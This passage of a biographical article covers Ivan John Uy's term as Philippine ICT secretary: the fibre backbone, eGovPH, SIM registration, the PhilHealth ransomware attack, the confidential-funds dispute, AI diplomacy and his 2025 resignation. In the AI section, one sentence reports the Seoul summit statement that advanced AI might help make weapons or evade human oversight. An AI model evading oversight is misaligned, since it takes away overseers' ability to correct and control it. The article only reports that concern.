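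A 2024 contract dispute is harder to blame on anyone else. Three companies supplied internet to remote areas from 15 February to 4 May that year without a signed contract or extension, and the DICT did not pay them. In 2026 the Commission on Audit granted their claim for 366.9 million pesos because reports signed by DICT officers showed that they had delivered the service, according to Manila Bulletin's *COA orders DICT to pay P366.9-M for internet subscription services in 2024* (2026). In 2023 Asiddao had complained that companies were demanding payment for projects from the previous administration that had no contract. Within a year, the new management had also received services without a contract.

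### Fibre, satellites and an island off Zamboanga

The National Fiber Backbone is a government-owned network meant to carry data between regions and connect local networks, offices and Wi-Fi sites. Its first phase runs 1,245 kilometres from Laoag, in the far north of Luzon, to Quezon City. The DICT avoided much of the digging by using idle fibre owned by the national electricity grid company, and it activated 28 nodes along the route, according to Manila Bulletin's *Monumental leap toward digitally empowered society* (2024). Meta, the owner of Facebook, led the consortium of private partners, according to the presidential broadcast office, RTVM (2024).

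Marcos launched the Laoag-Quezon City phase of the National Fiber Backbone on 19 April 2024, with an initial capacity of 600 gigabits per second. The government said it would serve more than 3,000 free Wi-Fi sites and save 346 government offices up to 145 million pesos a year. Five more phases were to follow by 2026 and raise internet penetration from 33% to 65%, according to the Inquirer's *Nat’l Fiber Backbone launched, starting with Laoag-QC phase* (2024).

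These were forecasts, and their 33% starting point is strange because the government's own estimate, which Marcos cited that July as too low, was that 77% of households had internet in 2022. The lower figure presumably measures something narrower, such as fixed connections. In July 2025, RTVM (2025) repeated the promise of a rise to 65%, still from "the current 33 percent".

The DICT's goal for 2024 was 2,800 kilometres of backbone. It fell well short because the second and third phases, which added 1,781 kilometres, opened only in July 2025, under Uy's successor, Henry Aguda. Uy had announced those phases shortly before he left, so he deserves some of the credit.

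Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, suits an archipelago because a customer needs only a dish and a clear view of the sky. The Inquirer's *DICT Secretary Ivan John Uy resigns* lists its licence among the events of his term but gives no date. The National Telecommunications Commission (NTC), a regulator attached to the DICT, is mainly responsible for such decisions, so the licence shows little about Uy's own work. He did welcome satellite providers, telling senators in December 2022 that three mobile companies were probably enough for a country where linking the islands costs so much, and that services such as Starlink would keep pressure on them to lower prices.

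Uy's favourite example of the benefits of connectivity was an island off Zamboanga, which he described at the same hearing as having 12,000 inhabitants and no previous internet connection. The Senate transcript spells its name "Sapol", which is probably Sacol. The DICT connected the island with radios that sent internet traffic 36 kilometres across the sea. Until then, residents had paid 200 pesos for a two-hour boat trip to Zamboanga City whenever they wanted to call relatives or apply for a permit. Uy said he wanted to do this all over the country, but he did not say what the link had cost or how many other islands could use the same method.

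### Online services and the national ID

Uy's plan for online government centred on eGovPH, a phone app that brings together the services of many agencies, including the health department, the state health insurer and the land transport office, and of hundreds of local governments. The app also includes eTravel, the online form that people complete when they enter or leave the country. A related system, eLGU, lets local governments handle business such as permits and payments online.

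These services rely on a data exchange that the DICT introduced in May 2023 and modelled on Estonia's X-Road. In such a system, each agency keeps its own records, and other agencies request the items they need over a secure connection. Citizens should therefore not have to submit the same document to several offices. The exchange served much the same aim as the common standards Uy had called for in 2010.

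The app had 11 million users and 120 million recorded uses by March 2025, according to the Inquirer's *DICT Secretary Ivan Uy’s legacy* (2025). Its users made up roughly a tenth of the population and averaged 11 uses each. The article is admiring and quotes nobody outside the DICT, so it is better evidence of what the department built than of whether people found it useful.

It does include one outside measure, the United Nations' E-Participation Index, in which the Philippines rose from 80th to 49th of 193 countries in 2024. The index measures how far governments use the internet to inform and consult the public. It does not measure whether permits arrive faster or officials take fewer bribes, the improvements Uy had promised.

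The Philippine Statistics Authority runs the national ID system, which registers people, records their fingerprints and other details, and assigns each person a permanent number. The DICT contributed the digital version of the ID, which people can show on a phone in place of a card.

By early 2025, the DICT had counted 85 million digital IDs and more than 100 million transactions using the national ID. Uy said that 85 million Filipinos had "secured" a digital ID. But only 11 million people used the government's main app, so the department probably generated most of the IDs from the statistics authority's existing registrations, and many holders had probably never opened theirs.

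### SIM registration

Uy also had to carry out Republic Act 11934, one of the first major laws of the Marcos presidency. The law, which Marcos signed in October 2022, requires everyone with a SIM to register it under their own name. Most Filipinos use prepaid SIMs, which shops had sold without asking who the buyer was. The government expected registration to reduce text scams because the police could trace the sender.

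Hontiveros raised the main objection at the December hearing. She cited Privacy International, a British charity that believes such laws rest on a flawed assumption about crime. She also cited a 2016 report by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which found no empirical evidence that mandatory registration directly reduces crime. The operators have an interest in the issue because they have to pay for registration, but Uy did not dispute the finding or offer evidence against it. He said there was no magic pill for crime and that criminals would look for other methods, but that the law would take one tool away from them.

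That case depended on the companies knowing who was registering. Senator Grace Poe, one of the law's authors, warned in December 2022 that the verification process in the implementing rules was vague, according to the Senate of the Philippines.

The rules took effect on 27 December 2022, with a registration deadline of 26 April 2023. Uy had warned in October that about 150 million prepaid SIMs would have to be registered in 180 days, according to the Inquirer's *DICT expects problems in SIM card registration* (2022). Four weeks into registration, he said that many phone owners had no signal at home and had to travel to register. Others had no valid ID. The DICT at first ruled out an extension. With four days left and more than half of subscribers still unregistered, Uy said he was open to one, according to GMA News' *DICT identifying gaps in SIM card registration process*. Marcos then moved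 the deadline to 25 July, and a five-day grace period followed.

The final count was 113,969,014 registered SIMs, according to ABS-CBN News' *More than 113 million SIMs registered as of July 30* (2023). That was 67.83% of the 168 million in use at the end of 2022, and more than 54 million unregistered SIMs lost service, SunStar (2023) reported. The DICT narrowly missed its target of 70% of all subscribers but beat its other target of 100 to 110 million SIMs in active use. Uy preferred the second measure and told reporters that many of the unregistered SIMs had belonged to telemarketers and scammers, according to the Manila Bulletin. Some surely had, but others would have been spares or belonged to people who never managed to register.

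The bigger problem was the quality of the registrations. In September 2023, the National Bureau of Investigation told senators that it had registered a SIM using a photo of a smiling monkey, according to the Senate's *Cayetano wants stricter implementation of SIM registration law* (2023). The NTC tightened the requirements in December 2023. In June 2024, however, Dy still said there was "no authentication" in the process and called for an audit of the database, according to The Philippine Star's *DICT wants audit of registered SIM cards* (2024). Uy set up a task force for annual audits in August 2024, a year after registration closed.

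In January 2025, after Interior Secretary Jonvic Remulla criticised the SIM registration law as ineffective, Uy gave his fullest account of what had gone wrong. He said that as the deadline approached, people in the provinces could not register because they had no ID, so any ID was accepted. "That was a disaster because even fake IDs were used," he said, according to the Inquirer's *DICT admits gaps in SIM registration, calls for stricter implementation*. Scammers had registered SIMs in bulk.

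To fix this, Uy wanted to make everyone register again with the digital national ID and cut off those who did not. According to *DICT to telcos* (Ronda, 2025), he thought existing law already allowed this. The plan might well have closed the gap, but he resigned less than six weeks later.

Scams continued after SIM registration. Poe described a "dramatic increase" in scam calls in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Inquirer editorial *Plugging loopholes in SIM card law* (2025). Registration may still have had some effect, since there might have been even more calls without it, and some scammers may have switched from texts to calls, much as Uy had predicted. But the DICT had accepted more than 100 million registrations without reliably checking registrants' identities, so the Philippine experience is a poor test of whether a well-run register would reduce crime.

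## Cybersecurity, artificial intelligence policy and resignation, 2022–2026

### The budget and the cybersecurity plan

Uy told senators in December 2022 that his department had lost half its cybersecurity budget for the year and had no money for equipment. He said the department had capable people who wanted to do the work, but that Congress had to supply "the ammunition", according to the Senate of the Philippines.

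The mobile company DITO, which China Telecom backs, had an agreement to put cell towers inside Philippine military camps, and some commentators feared that Beijing could use them for spying. Senator Hontiveros asked Uy what he would do in the next six months to reduce such risks. He talked about recent cyberattacks on Albania and Montenegro, and said the Philippines had to prepare for attacks by foreign states as well as criminals. He also mentioned regular meetings with police, military and intelligence agencies, and a joint working group with the United States that he had belonged to for more than a decade, but he did not discuss the towers.

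Uy promised a National Cybersecurity Plan for 2023 to 2028 by the middle of 2023. The DICT wrote it, but President Marcos did not adopt it until 4 April 2024, about nine months after that deadline. Its aim is a "trusted, secured, and resilient cyberspace for every Filipino", according to Malacañang's *Executive Order No. 58* (2024).

The order requires every national agency and government-owned corporation to write and carry out its own cybersecurity plan in line with the national one, but only encourages local governments to do so. The DICT has to monitor progress, give other agencies technical help and send the president a "bi-annual" report. The order sets no deadline for the agencies' plans and no penalty for an agency that ignores it. It also provides no new money, so agencies must pay from their existing budgets at first and then ask Congress for more in the usual way. Uy was therefore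 given a mandate to coordinate the government's defences without the equipment budget he had asked for.

In January 2025 he credited the plan with raising the Philippines to the second tier of an index, presumably the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, which the Philippine Embassy in Bangkok's *Philippines Champions Digital Transformation in ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting in Bangkok* (2025) calls the United Nations Global Security Index. The plan may have helped, since countries score on the ITU index largely by having laws, strategies and agencies in place. But a higher score is weak evidence that government systems had become harder to break into.

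### The PhilHealth attack

The plan was already late when criminals attacked the Philippine Health Insurance Corporation (PhilHealth), the state health insurer, on 22 September 2023. They used Medusa, a type of ransomware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. They had also copied data and threatened to publish it unless PhilHealth paid $300,000, or about 17 million pesos.

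PhilHealth disconnected its website, member portal and electronic claims system to contain the damage, and branches went back to processing transactions by hand, as the Philippine News Agency reported in *DICT restoring PhilHealth systems affected by ransomware* (2023). The DICT sent its national computer emergency response team to the insurer's head office to put security measures in place. Six days after the attack, the DICT was still working to restore the systems, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT working on 'full restoration' of compromised PhilHealth system* (2023).

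Uy set up a team to find out how the attackers had got in. According to *Hackers demand $300000 ransom from PhilHealth*, he said government policy was to "never pay any ransom at all." PhilHealth also refused to pay, and the attackers released the data.

Officials were at first reassuring about what the attackers had taken. PhilHealth's *Urgent Notice to the Public* (2023), issued on 2 October, said the attack had compromised data on some servers and workstations but left the main database intact. Two days later, DICT undersecretary Jeffrey Ian Dy also said the ransomware had not hit the membership database, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT assures PhilHealth members' data 'not hit' by ransomware attack* (2023). BusinessWorld's *Medusa attack against PhilHealth* reported that the notes and worksheets in the leak mostly exposed employees, not members.

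The leak was large, however. On 6 October the National Privacy Commission finished a first analysis of 650 gigabytes of compressed files and found personal data in part of them. In *Heightened Vigilance Against Counterfeit PhilHealth IDs* (2023), it warned organisations to watch for counterfeit PhilHealth cards. On 9 October Uy said the breach had affected millions of people, and that the attackers might sell the data to scammers because they had not received their ransom. His statement does not necessarily contradict Dy's, because staff could have kept copies of members' records on their own machines, in which case the attackers would not have needed the main database. But members who had read the earlier assurances would have had good reason to think their data was safe.

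PhilHealth's antivirus subscription had expired on 15 April, and the insurer blamed complicated government procurement rules for not renewing it promptly. Dy said the ransomware had been in PhilHealth's systems since June, so the attackers got in after the software lapsed and apparently went unnoticed for about three months. Working antivirus software could well have caught them, though nobody has shown that it would have.

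Uy said that some of the DICT's firewall and cybersecurity subscriptions would expire early in 2024, and that the department needed at least 600 million pesos for renewals, new equipment and training. Without the money "we'll end up like PhilHealth", he told CNN Philippines, according to GMA News' *Confidential funds removal to affect efforts vs. cyber threats*. The comparison was imperfect, because PhilHealth had blamed slow purchasing rather than a shortage of money. The DICT had also been slow to spend its existing budget.

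### The dispute over confidential funds

Uy made his appeal during a dispute over a separate type of funding, called confidential funds. Philippine agencies can ask Congress for this money, which pays for surveillance and gets much less outside scrutiny than ordinary spending. The DICT had received none for 2023 and wanted 300 million pesos for 2024.

On 13 September, before the PhilHealth attack, Uy said the department needed the funds to gather intelligence on scam syndicates, which he described as well financed and highly technical. *'It is essential'* (Manahan, 2023) quotes him as saying "Our hands are tied" without the proper tools. Budget Secretary Amenah Pangandaman gave another reason, arguing that the government's cybersecurity projects would be useless if their technical specifications were published. The DICT did not explain how it would divide the money between secret purchases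 of cyber defences and secret work against criminals.

Senator Grace Poe, who handled the DICT's budget in the Senate, was unconvinced at first. The request was the fourth largest for confidential funds among all agencies, and she said the department had to prove it needed the money given its "dismal" use of its existing budget, according to GMA News' *Grace Poe wants DICT to prove need for P300-M confidential funds*.

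The House of Representatives went further in October and removed 1.23 billion pesos in confidential funds from the DICT and four other civilian agencies. Citing tension in the West Philippine Sea, the Philippine name for waters that China also claims, House leaders wanted to move such money to agencies whose main job was intelligence or national defence. Representative Stella Quimbo said the House had also considered how well agencies had used their earlier budgets, according to the Philippine News Agency's *House removes P1.23B in confidential funds of civilian agencies*. The DICT instead got 25 million pesos for operating expenses, which Uy said was just enough for salaries.

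Uy responded that the decision to remove the confidential funds announced to the world that "we are not interested in protecting our cyber borders". He also argued that paying for security through the regular budget could show criminals how well protected the country was, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT to ask Senate to reconsider removal of confidential funds* (2023).

The Senate found a compromise in November. Poe now said the DICT had made "a quite strong case", as the Inquirer reported in *No more secret funds as DICT gets P280M ‘line budget’ instead*, but the Senate gave it 280 million pesos in ordinary items that state auditors could examine. Manila Bulletin's *'It will be very challenging'* (2023) listed them:

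| Item | Million pesos |
|---|---|
| Extended detection and response | 79.7 |
| Network detection and response | 72.3 |
| Security operations software | 48.2 |
| Mobile security operations centre | 40.0 |
| Tools for finding weaknesses and testing defences | 20.0 |
| Staff to monitor the national security operations centre | 19.8 |

More than half of the money was for the first two items, which are systems that look for intruders on computers and networks. This was much closer to Uy's request to senators in December 2022 than to his request in September. None of the items was for undercover work against scammers. The list also weakens Pangandaman's argument, since it shows the public what kind of products the DICT would buy but not how it would set them up.

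Uy said the limits would be "very challenging" but that he would work with whatever Congress gave him, and that he might ask for a supplementary budget. On 30 November, when the two chambers met to reconcile their versions of the budget, Senator Sonny Angara said the DICT was still appealing for at least part of the confidential funds and that the conference was considering it, according to Bacelonia (2023), in *Bicam considers restoration of DICT confidential funds*. It is unclear whether the final budget restored any.

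### Artificial intelligence

Uy's work on artificial intelligence (AI) was mostly diplomatic. In February 2023 he chaired a meeting of digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) on the Philippine island of Boracay. The ministers welcomed plans to develop a regional guide on AI governance and ethics that year, according to their joint statement, which Singapore's digital ministry published as *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (MDDI, 2023).

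ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the finished guide in Singapore a year later, as a practical tool for organisations that use AI. They also backed a new working group on AI governance, which would begin with generative AI, according to ASEAN (2024). Uy had just handed the chair to Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo. The guide took shape during his year in charge, but there is no sign that he wrote any of it or argued for particular provisions. In *Secretary Ivan John Uy with ASEAN Digital Ministers* (2024), his undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue listed the priorities of the Philippine chairmanship as cybersecurity, innovation, citizen-centred government and digital inclusion, without naming AI separately. Singapore has led the working group since it began in March 2024, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*.

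Uy also represented the Philippines in wider talks on AI safety. The British Embassy Manila announced in October 2023, in *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*, that the DICT would attend the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, with Uy taking part. He joined ministers from 26 other countries and the European Union at the follow-up summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. Their non-binding joint statement recognised that advanced AI might help people make chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which such risks become severe. Batapa-Sigue (2024), in *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit*, quoted Uy calling in general terms for safety, innovation and inclusivity.

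In a 2024 interview, Uy warned that deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people, could do great damage if released a few days before an election because the victim would have no time to deny them, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *Cybercrime, deep fakes are worldwide scourge that must be addressed*. The government had recently exposed a faked recording of Marcos ordering military action against a foreign country. Uy said the DICT was working on software against cybercrime and misinformation to add to the government's app. In October 2024 he said the department was working with AI providers to stop deepfakes from influencing the May 2025 midterm elections, according to ABS-CBN's *Philippines working with AI providers to root out deepfakes* (2024).

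Uy wanted one broad law against online harm, as in Singapore, covering scams, phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, rather than "bits and pieces of legislation" for each problem, according to GMA News' *DICT* (2024). But on 29 January 2025, with several AI bills before the House, he warned that "over-legislation can stymie innovation". One bill would have fined people who made or spread undisclosed deepfakes up to 5 million pesos. Another would have created a separate authority for AI policy. In the remarks that Manalo (2025) reported in *DICT chief*, Uy did not endorse or reject any of the bills by name, and said only that the rules should follow good practice abroad and ensure safe and ethical use. The two positions are compatible if he meant that the law should punish harmful conduct but regulate the technology itself lightly. He did not say this explicitly, though, and a law that covers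 misinformation could be very broad.

In Uy's last weeks as secretary, the DICT tried to take the lead on AI policy. From 18 February, it held a four-day course on AI ethics and governance for officials and regulators with Britain's Alan Turing Institute (Batapa-Sigue, 2025, *Strengthening AI Governance and Ethics in the Philippines with Expert Training*). It also argued that AI governance belonged with the DICT rather than several agencies (SAMENA Trends, 2025, reprinting Batapa-Sigue's post). On 21 February, Ronda (2025) reported in *DICT leads creation of AI regulations* that the department was starting work on national standards and rules for AI, and that Batapa-Sigue had repeated Uy's caution about over-regulation.

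The bid had little success. No law or executive order has put one agency in charge, and the science department leads the national AI strategy, according to the Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* Batapa-Sigue later credited Uy's leadership with a first AI governance meeting of 43 representatives from government, universities, industry and civil society. She dated it to April 2025 in *AI Governance with Purpose* (2025). Uy had left office about a month earlier, so he could at most have started the preparations.

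### The resignation

Marcos accepted Uy's resignation on Thursday, 6 March 2025. Palace press officer Claire Castro told a briefing that day that she had no information that Uy had resigned, according to the Daily Tribune (2025), then confirmed it to reporters by text message. DICT staff seemed not to know, and one called the report "fake news", according to *DICT chief Uy resigns, BBM accepts* (Romero, 2025). The department confirmed the resignation on Friday and praised Uy's work on online services, free Wi-Fi and the cybersecurity plan.

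Castro did not answer when reporters asked why Uy had resigned. Uy expressed "deep gratitude" to Marcos for the chance to serve, according to ABS-CBN's *DICT chief Ivan Uy resigns* (2025). He did not explain his decision and does not seem to have done so publicly since.

Uy was the third cabinet member to leave in less than a month. Transportation Secretary Jaime Bautista resigned on 13 February, citing his health. A week later Cesar Chavez, the acting communications secretary, announced that he had submitted his resignation because he had failed to meet expectations. Marcos was reviewing his cabinet's performance at the time, and rumours that Uy would be next began after Bautista left, according to *DICT Secretary Ivan John Uy resigns*. Uy continued to work normally during this period. He discussed cybersecurity cooperation with the Philippine ambassador to Australia on 18 February, according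 to the Philippine Embassy in Canberra's *DICT Secretary Ivan Uy and Ambassador Antonio Morales to Forge Stronger Cybersecurity* (2025), and announced new phases of the fibre network about a week before he resigned.

The only specific explanation in the press for his exit was that he travelled too much. Daily Tribune's *Palace confirms Ivan Uy's exit from DICT* cited unnamed "some reports" that critics, also unnamed, had complained about his "alleged frequent trips overseas" and their effect on the DICT's performance. In October 2022, three months into his term, Newsbytes.PH had already noted that he had recently visited Switzerland, Indonesia, Singapore, the United States and Romania on official business.

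Uy travelled often. Between November 2023 and January 2025 he went to San Francisco, Singapore twice, Seoul twice, Sydney and Bangkok, and he may have made other trips. But these were for summits and ministerial meetings, which are part of an ICT secretary's job, and his trip to Romania had helped the country win a seat on the ITU's council. Nobody has publicly identified a decision that Uy delayed or a project that suffered because he was abroad. The review could just as well have been decided by the DICT's unspent budget or the weak checks in SIM registration, or Uy may have had private reasons to leave. Without a statement from him or Marcos, there is no good way to tell which explanation is right.

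### Successors and later activity

Early reports suggested that Dy would run the department temporarily, but on 10 March the Palace named another undersecretary, Paul Mercado, as officer in charge, according to ABS-CBN's *Paul Mercado is new DICT officer-in-charge after Ivan Uy’s exit*. Mercado held the post for ten days.

Marcos appointed Henry Aguda as secretary on 20 March. Aguda had been chief executive of UnionDigital Bank and had held senior technology jobs at telecommunications companies, including Globe, according to Gita-Carlos (2025). He had also led the digital infrastructure work of a private-sector council that advised Marcos. He had a mathematics degree and, like Uy, a law degree from the University of the Philippines.

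Aguda served for about 19 months. Robert Joseph de Claro, the head of the state pension fund for private-sector workers, replaced him, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SSS chief Robert Joseph de Claro takes oath as new DICT secretary* (13 October 2026). De Claro has a background in information technology and corporate management.

No new post or legal practice is on record for Uy since he resigned. His one documented appearance was at the DICT's tenth anniversary on 9 June 2026, where he joined Aguda and Rodolfo Salalima, the department's first secretary. Gregorio Honasan sent a video message. The three former secretaries talked about the department's creation and early difficulties, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Ex-DICT chiefs attend agency's 10th anniversary rites* (2026). The DICT also opened a permanent exhibit on its past and present leaders at its Quezon City headquarters.
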